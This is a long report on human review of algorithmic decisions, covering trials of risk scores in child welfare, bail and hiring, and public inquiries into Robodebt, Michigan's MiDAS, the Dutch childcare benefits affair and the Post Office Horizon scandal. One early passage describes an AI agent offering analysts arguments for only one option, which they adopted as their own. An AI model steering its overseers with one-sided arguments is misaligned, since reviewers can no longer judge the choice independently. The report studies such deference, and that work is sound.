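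The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. A reviewer can therefore pass on a biased machine's errors and add bias to a fair machine's results. The study also shows why discrimination is hard to catch one case at a time. A recruiter may see nothing odd in one woman's rejection, because the unfairness appears only across many decisions about similar men and women. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. This suggests that some of them judged decisions by a different standard from the one the researchers were testing, as a benefits officer might if her agency rewarded savings.

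### When professionals defer and when they resist

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. The Danish doctors trusted an AI less than a test they knew well, whereas Dratsch and colleagues compared right AI suggestions with wrong ones. A doctor could give an AI less weight than a dipstick and still make more mistakes when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The same doctor could therefore give the AI too little weight in some cases and too much in others.

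The timing of the advice may explain part of the remaining differences. The Danish doctors committed to an estimate before they saw the AI's prediction, whereas Anthropic's analysts usually had no stated position when the agent gave its view. Someone who has already reached a conclusion can compare it with the machine's. This helps only up to a point, since analysts who had taken a side still gave it up in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed.

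The agent, which was doing most of the work, also gave the analysts arguments for one option, and they used these arguments as their own. The Danish doctors received only a prediction, which is easy to discount. An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake if it exposes a false premise. If every argument is sound and only the opposing ones are missing, the explanation mainly makes the choice easier to defend.

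Expertise seems to help most when it lets the reviewer see something in the case that contradicts the machine. An experienced radiologist may recognise a harmless shadow that a beginner would not. Years of teaching gave no such advantage in the Greek experiment, because even a beginner could count the correct answers. Analysts who knew their methods well could not prove either defensible option wrong. Professionals who have good evidence of their own can still err by giving it too much weight, as the radiologists reading chest X-rays did.

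The kind of error matters too. The Greek teachers gave an AI's marks extra weight when they were harsh but not when they were generous. If benefits officers reacted in the same way, they would be slower to correct a wrong refusal than a wrong payment, and wrong refusals usually do more harm. Nobody has shown that they would, and the two settings differ because refusing a benefit saves money, while marking harshly does not.

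These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in profession, country and task, so none is established. A stronger test would keep the cases the same and vary only whether professionals have to record their own view first and what happens to them if they disagree. None of these experiments varied the consequences of disagreeing.

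## Records of deployed systems: were the overrides right?

In deployed systems, an override can send an investigator to a family's home or keep a defendant in jail. To judge whether it was right, researchers need to know either that the machine had made a mistake or what happened after the decision. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced a rare set of known mistakes.

### A faulty score on a child-welfare hotline

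Workers on Allegheny County's hotline take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses administrative records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. It turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more produces a "mandatory" flag, but a worker can decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

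*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault discovered some time later. Some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, but some were too low or too high. The researchers could identify the wrong scores by comparing them with recalculated ones.

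The screen might show the same score for two families when one score was right and the other should have been higher. Workers who relied on the screen alone would treat them alike. The fault created a *natural experiment*, in which an accident, not a researcher, varies what people see.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of families whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. If a family should have had a mandatory flag, workers were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was. They investigated 66 per cent of all families displayed with a flag, and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

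Workers gave the tool some weight. Among families whose correct score called for a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards. But the figures don't show that anyone recognised a particular score as wrong. A worker who listened to the call, read the file and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. Workers could do this because they had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed, and those records still held the correct history. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, without that practice, would do as well.

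The figures also mean that workers rejected 43 per cent of mistaken flags and 34 per cent of all flags. A correctly calculated flag can still be a poor reason to investigate. For example, a family with a long history may get a high score when the latest call describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. The two percentages are therefore not a catch rate and a false-override rate.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the fault had not affected cases at random. They could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Workers were more likely to investigate families whose scores were too low than families with the same correct score and no error, and those investigations more often led to services. The affected families therefore seem to have been at higher risk than their correct scores indicated. If the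 danger was obvious from the call, catching these errors took less skill than the first study suggests.

Workers may have found mistaken flags harder to override. They seemed to investigate wrongly flagged families more often than similar families without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, so Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint of commission errors, not proof. Having to get a supervisor's approval may have discouraged overrides, as having to type in corrections did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

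### Outcomes that nobody sees

Unless the county had investigated a family, researchers could not check whether it received services. When workers chose not to investigate, no social worker visited to find out whether the children were safe. This is the *selective-labels problem*, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome needed to judge that decision.

Suppose a bail algorithm recommends releasing a defendant and the judge detains him. Her override was wrong if he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, but nobody can see what he would have done. The opposite override is easier to assess, because if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice, the court will usually learn whether he returns.

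A researcher might use released defendants with the same score to estimate what this man would have done if he had been released. But the judge may have detained him because he threatened a witness, which the score leaves out. The released defendants would then be safer than he was, and the comparison would make her override look worse than it was.

Differences between judges can help estimate what would have happened if detained defendants had been released. In an invented example, a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 70, of whom seven get into trouble. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 do. Assuming that both judges rank defendants in the same order, the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have, plus 20 more, and eight of those 20 get into trouble. That rate of 40 per cent is an estimate for some of the people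 the strict judge detained, but not for the ten whom both would detain.

Fogliato and colleagues dealt with the problem by using outcomes only for families that workers had investigated. Their results can therefore indicate whether an investigation was worthwhile, but not how many children workers wrongly left alone.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues used records from the same hotline to ask whether workers' overrides widened or narrowed the tool's racial gap. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis using corrected data from the county. The table gives the share of children whose families the county investigated, or would have investigated if it had acted on every high-risk score. It leaves out cases in which workers had no choice.

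| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

With the tool, the racial gap in workers' investigation rates stayed roughly the same as before, and was much smaller than the tool's own gap. Part of the difference between the two gaps could arise because the tool alone would have investigated more children of both races. Fogliato and colleagues removed this effect by holding the total number of investigations constant. On their figures, the tool alone would have investigated 66 per cent of cases involving Black children and 51 per cent of others, a gap of 15 points. Workers investigated 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points. The workers' gap was thus six points smaller than the tool's, compared with almost eleven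 points smaller before the adjustment.

A smaller gap doesn't show that the overrides were right, and the accuracy figures changed when the data were corrected. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, and workers were right for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

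Selective labels make even the corrected figures hard to interpret. The figures compare decisions with the events the tool predicts, but an investigation can affect whether the authorities remove a child. Workers also differed from the tool in which outcomes they considered important, so the figures partly measure how well they did a job they were not trying to do.

### Trials that followed children after the decision

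Hospital records can avoid this problem, because they include a child's broken arm whether or not anyone investigated the family. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) used such records in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the county would place a child in foster care within two years. The score summarised family history that workers could already look up and did not use the new allegation.

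The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injury by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this fell just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely significant (p = 0.046).

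Workers with the tool chose different children to investigate, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The children they did not investigate went on to have somewhat fewer of these hospital visits than the children whom teams without the tool did not investigate. Since the county had investigated neither group, this suggests that workers had become better at recognising who was safe, although the result was also only marginally significant.

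Meeting notes suggest how the score could still help workers who did not follow it. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether events were new or old. Most of the benefit came in cases where the notes recorded uncertainty or discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think workers spent less effort piecing together a family's history because they had the score, which left them more attention for what had changed.

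The trial compared workers with the tool to workers without it. The law did not allow a third group in which the tool decided alone, so the trial could not directly test whether overrides improved on the tool's scores. Grimon and Mills estimate from the trial's data that workers using the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone, but the estimate relies on assumptions about decisions nobody made. Some of their other results have changed between drafts. An earlier draft reported that workers with the tool investigated slightly fewer high-scoring children. The researchers later traced this result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

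Supervisors responded more directly to the score in a second trial. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who received a risk score increased foster-care placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

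Later reports are a weaker measure than hospital visits, because they depend on whether a teacher or police officer decides to call. In Colorado, hospital visits for likely maltreatment fell, but repeat reports did not clearly fall. Still, both trials are evidence that scores can help staff who remain free to disagree with them. Colorado staff improved their choices without following high scores more often, and Northampton staff gave more help to the children with the highest scores.

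### Judges and risk scores

The evidence from courts is less encouraging. Virginia judges received predictions of reoffending when sentencing people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version, they reported that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were explicitly told that the assessments were meant to reduce prison populations, according to the abstract of a talk Stevenson gave at HDSI (2021), a data science initiative at Harvard.

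Stevenson and Doleac handled the selective-labels problem by looking at overall results after the change, so they did not have to guess what each defendant would have done under a different sentence, but their main result cannot separate right overrides from wrong ones. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge might give a young man a short sentence because she considers him less to blame, even if she accepts that he is likely to reoffend. That override would count against her on public safety, though it might be what she intended.

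A change to Kentucky's bail system made it possible to test whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions independently of the prediction behind it. Before June 2011, judges saw a risk score. From then on, they also saw a recommendation of lenient bail if the score was below a cut-off. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that these recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that decisions changed even though the predictions had not.

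Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, she can point out that the system recommended leniency. This explanation fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but a judge might also follow a recommendation because she thinks its designers know more than she does.

According to Albright, some judges followed the tool more than others, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Discretion therefore worked against Black defendants in Kentucky, whereas in Allegheny County it kept the racial gap smaller than the tool's. Albright's design avoids the selective-labels problem because it measures the effect on judges' decisions, which are always recorded, but it does not show whether the extra leniency was a mistake.

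In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether the overrides were right, using data on bail decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards. Outcomes were missing for detained defendants, so they developed quasi-experimental methods, which use chance-like variation in existing records in place of an experiment.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random, according to the 2023 version of the paper. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

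The 90 per cent figure is the share of judges whose overrides do worse on average, so those judges may still have made some good overrides. Accuracy here concerns only misconduct before trial, and judges may care about other things too. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that judges generally override an algorithm because they have important information that it lacks. The minority of judges whose overrides did better are a reason to measure individual reviewers before removing everyone's discretion.

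In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. The judges may have been trying to avoid blame for releasing someone against advice, without getting better at spotting who was dangerous.

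### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined a setting where mistakes are less serious but easier to measure. Fifteen firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired without it. Longer stays mattered because replacing and training staff was expensive.

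The selective labels problem arises here too, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers therefore compared managers who had similar pools of applicants. Those who more often appeared to hire against the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had been using valuable private knowledge, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

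The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the applicant pools were similar. A manager who often overrules the test may also run an unpleasant workplace, which people would leave whether the test or the manager chose them. A manager might also prefer a brilliant worker who stays six months to a mediocre one who stays a year. But the finding agrees with the results for most bail judges, and with Dawes, Faust and Meehl's warning that experts find too many exceptions.

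### Why field results differ from experiments

Skitka's students followed most of their computer's wrong instructions, while hotline workers left about a third of flagged families uninvestigated, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. The difference may be partly due to the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on automation bias has mostly used *diagnostic* tasks, such as detecting a fault in a cockpit, where somebody could in principle know the answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used *prognostic* tasks, such as forecasting who will reoffend. Nobody can confirm a forecast when it is made, so a reviewer who prefers her own opinion sees little immediate evidence against it.

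The same distinction helps explain when field overrides worked. A zero for a family with a long history is a gross error, and a worker with the file open can avoid its effects without predicting anything. Beck and colleagues' volunteers likewise caught swapped digits far more often than errors of interpretation. Most bail cases contain no gross error. The algorithm has combined its facts correctly, and the judge must decide whether something else outweighs them.

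The call often gave hotline teams other clearly relevant information, which the Colorado score did not use. A judge also sees and hears the defendant, but Grove, Zald and colleagues' results on interviews suggest that a person's manner in court may be poor evidence of what he will do next.

The findings conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. The child-protection trials compared staff who had a score with staff who didn't, while Angelova and colleagues compared judges' overrides with the algorithm. A judge could make better decisions with a score than without one and still reduce accuracy each time she departs from it. The laboratory fact-checkers showed a similar pattern.

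The records also come from organisations that let researchers examine them. De-Arteaga and colleagues remark that faults like Allegheny County's are not uncommon, but that agencies are rarely open about them. Staff may find it easier to disagree with the machine at an agency that discloses a fault and keeps its old records available to them, so the catch rate there could be higher than at agencies whose errors stay hidden.

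## Public inquiries into four failures

Agencies that hide their faults rarely invite researchers in, but a public inquiry can force them to reveal what employees knew and what happened when they objected. Few experiments or case records show this. Because inquiries cover only failures, they cannot show how often human review works, and a success rate calculated from them would make reviewers look worse than they are.

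### Robodebt's averaging rule

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to find people who might have been overpaid welfare benefits. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, often as a single total for the year. If that figure differed from the income the worker had reported to the department, the system prompted her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the total, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

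Australian law, however, based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. She claims benefits only in the 13 fortnights when she has no work, and truthfully reports no income. The averaged figures show her earning A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

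The size of her supposed debt depends on the benefit. In an invented example, the benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. She was entitled to the full A$500, so she owes nothing. But with an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$100, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. Robodebt could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,720.

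The annual total in this example is correct, but averaging it misstates fortnightly income when earnings are irregular, as hers were. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who reported to the commission, notes that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

### How Robodebt removed the human check

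Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Its compliance officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer looked at the evidence on file and contacted the person. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that it reflected her real income.

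Under Robodebt, a discrepancy that the person did not disprove could become a debt without an officer examining it. The government planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and its expected savings depended on involving very few staff. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. Checking every case the old way would have required roughly 50 times as many reviews.

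Many people had little chance of disproving a debt. The department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months, but the system's questions covered earnings from up to five years earlier. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some people's letters went to old addresses, and they first learned of the debt when a debt collector called.

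The department had evidence of this problem before the full launch. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, from the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, reproduces the commission's inference that about 60 per cent of planned cases could end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. That figure measures how often the department used a bad method, and some of those people may have owed something, though probably a different amount.

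According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission called the automated rules "extremely rigid" because they stayed in place until a person changed them. In Schauer's terms, the rules were entrenched, and the people who applied them every day had no power to change them.

### Warnings inside the Australian government

Staff at Social Services, the separate department responsible for welfare policy, identified the fault before the scheme existed. Macdonald (2023) traces their warnings in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required employment income to be assessed by the fortnight. The department's lawyers raised the same concern. In January 2015 other officials at Social Services wrote that the plan would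 need new legislation and was likely to be unlawful without it.

In February 2015, Human Services told ministers about advice that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed that officials should develop the idea along with any necessary legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed this.

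Staff who handled the cases noticed the problem too. Early in 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She described this as taking part in a fraud. In February 2017 she wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, because she feared others were misleading Campbell about how far the procedure had changed. The Canberra Times reports that warnings like hers went unheeded.

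Another long-serving employee went to a journalist in January 2017. According to a summary of her complaints, officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after the complaint reached him, but none of them dealt with the wrong debts. A media statement dismissed the allegations as incorrect, although the department had recognised that it needed to introduce a manual check. The commission saw this check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

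The organisations meant to oversee the department did not stop the scheme either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals from welfare recipients, cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging in others. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished, which made it easier for the department to ignore what they implied for other debts.

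When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services at first gave him only a new internal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort. When he asked for the earlier advice, officials falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the plan to meet their concerns. He then reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited his report as proof that the system was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never obtained a final version.

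Two people took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November, the government announced it would stop relying on the data alone.

### Compensation and misconduct after Robodebt

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. These sums include every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so they do not measure how much people actually owed. The commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them.

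Robodebt group members received about A$112 million in 2022 from an earlier class action settlement. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which gives an average of A$3,800 each from the new settlement. The law firm running the scheme expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. For people who chose an individual assessment, it expects payments to begin in mid-2028.

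Few officials have faced penalties. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 of the 16 current and former officials investigated breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The four still in the public service received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. ACOSS, a federation of welfare organisations, notes that Campbell and another former department head, Renée Leon, together committed 25 breaches but were not sanctioned because they had left.

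The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the anti-corruption commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Macdonald's list of early warnings includes an email Wilson sent in January 2015 about income "smoothing", another name for averaging. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

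The two inquiries reached different conclusions about Morrison. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Royal Commission had referred him for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption body found no corrupt conduct and attributed his failure to recognise misleading advice to the departments that gave it. In a Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*|statement

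 he welcomed the findings as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. A finding on corruption does not settle whether a minister who knew that the plan might need legislation should have asked why that requirement had disappeared.

### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency also averaged wages, and it treated the resulting discrepancies as possible fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, identified suspected cases and assessed penalties, and for many claimants no employee took part. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight.

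Averaging worked against claimants in the same way as in Australia. If an employer reported $6,500 in wages for a 13-week quarter, the agency could treat the worker as having earned $500 every week. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have hidden wages.

The agency later reviewed its own findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reported on an early batch of 22,427 cases, of which the agency decided that 20,965, or 93 per cent, were not fraud. The final results appeared in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

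| How the agency had reached its fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Few agencies have published such a direct comparison. If the two groups had started out alike, the investigators would have done very well. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations from the computer were false and that investigators never dropped a true one. They would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 false accusations, or 86 per cent, to bring the false share of the remainder down to 44 per cent.

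The groups probably differed from the start. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) says that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, so some of the difference may come from what claimants told the agency, regardless of who evaluated it. The computer may also have referred cases with stronger evidence of fraud, which would make the investigators look better than they were. If it instead referred the most doubtful cases, the table understates the investigators' contribution.

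The agency reversed almost half of the findings in which staff had been involved, and many of the errors came from its own rule. In interim figures for this group from Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72 per cent of 6,872 reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. Employees had let the averaging stand in nearly 5,000 cases. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. Staff may have caught other kinds of error while passing this one on, much as Beck and colleagues' volunteers caught swapped digits but missed mistakes about the reporting rules.

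Some claimants still owed money after the agency reversed its fraud findings against them. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Many employers were reluctant to do so, and some of those claimants may have committed fraud. The final review left out 4,955 cases already resolved on appeal. The percentages therefore measure how many old findings the agency was prepared to defend in 2017, when it was under political pressure to correct its mistakes.

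The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and a court settlement in 2017 made the change binding. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan's case has the best figures of the four but almost no evidence about employees' motives, because the agency's announcements do not describe what employees knew about the errors while MiDAS was running or whether any of them objected.

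### The Dutch rule, risk model and officials

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a harsh repayment rule and the conduct of tax authority officials caused much of the damage. The authority also used an algorithm, which people often blame for the affair.

The authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs, and parents had to pay a share themselves. If a parent could not later prove that she had paid her full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parent owed €2,000. If she could document only €1,500 of her share, she would have to repay the full €10,000. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the undocumented cost, she would have repaid about €417.

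Officials said the law required this, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed. Unlike most reviewers, its judges could examine the rule itself, and they still upheld it. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the authority could consider proportionality. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that lawmakers, ministers, the tax authority and the courts had all contributed.

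From 2013, a risk model scored applications for benefits, and employees examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model's use of Dutch or foreign nationality as an indicator was discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that employees received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

Careful checking could not have removed this bias. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign families apply, and one in ten in each group has a gap in its paperwork. The model sends 100 of the Dutch files and 500 of the foreign ones to staff. If staff check every file correctly, they will find gaps in about ten Dutch files and 50 foreign ones. Under the all-or-nothing rule, five times as many foreign families as Dutch ones will lose a year's benefit. Each decision follows the rule, and an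 employee who sees only the selected files cannot notice the difference.

Officials also did harm without the model. In 2014, a team looking for organised fraud stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency, before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Later that year, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct and also recommended compensation. Parliament did not see Palmen's memo until 2020.

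The authority demanded tens of thousands of euros from some families, and the affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. A fairer risk model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the authority would still have demanded the same amount from a parent with one missing receipt.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, calculated how much money each British post office branch should hold, rather than deciding benefits or fines. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 and held sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many branches, responsible for shortfalls.

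A software error could create a shortfall without anyone taking money. Suppose a customer deposits £500 and Horizon records the deposit twice. The accounts then show £1,000 in extra cash, but the till has gained only £500. The sub-postmaster appears to be £500 short and has to make up the difference. If she signs the accounts as correct to keep her branch open, she may also face a charge of false accounting.

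The Post Office investigated such cases and brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it decided whom to charge while also trying to recover its own money. Its investigators could have looked for a technical cause before accusing anyone. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on evidence from Horizon.

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could try to rebut this presumption, but the records of Horizon's faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. A sub-postmaster could often show only that the money did not match Horizon's figures, which was also the prosecution's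 evidence.

The presumption is reasonable for a device with obvious faults, such as a stopped clock, but Horizon could work correctly in thousands of branches and still produce a false balance in one. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs could cause apparent shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to disclose problems with the system.

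People at the Post Office had reason to doubt Horizon well before then. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office still kept defending the system for years, including in the High Court.

The government later set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) sat for 226 days and heard oral evidence from 298 witnesses. Its first volume, published on 8 July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*, Williams was satisfied that senior employees and some less senior ones "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. That wording covers employees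 who might have lied as well as those, far less to blame, who might have trusted the system carelessly.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry will give its detailed answer in the rest of its report, which will cover who knew what and when, according to its *End of year newsletter* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the report and called even that "deeply unlikely". Police are waiting for the report before they recommend charges.

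The first volume describes wrongful imprisonment, damaged reputations and people who died before receiving compensation. In *We apologise unreservedly*, Post Office chair Nigel Railton said that more than £1.2 billion had been paid to 9,100 people so far. He had earlier acknowledged that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025). Postmasters were usually the first to see that a balance was wrong, but they had no power to correct it.

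### Did staff trust the machine?

Trust in computers, a common explanation for failures like these, fits only some of the people involved. Taylor examined individual cases, saw that the debts were false and told her superiors. Palmen also recognised that her employer was in the wrong. Neither deferred to the computer, so teaching them about automation bias would have changed nothing. They needed the authority to stop a debt, or a superior willing to use it.

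The misconduct findings also make trust a less likely explanation for some senior officials' conduct. Two years before she misled the Ombudsman, Wilson had doubts about averaging. Withnell concealed from another department what the scheme involved, which he would not have needed to do if he had believed it was plainly lawful. Robodebt's promised savings depended on automation, so restoring the old checks would have meant giving up much of the money.

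Trust is a more plausible explanation for the conduct of people further from the cases. The Ombudsman, whom officials had misled about the legal advice, accepted that the coded rules reflected the law. Criminal courts accepted Horizon's balances partly because of a legal presumption that computers worked. Both relied on an institution's assurances about its machine, and better access to the institution's records might have protected them more than general scepticism about software.

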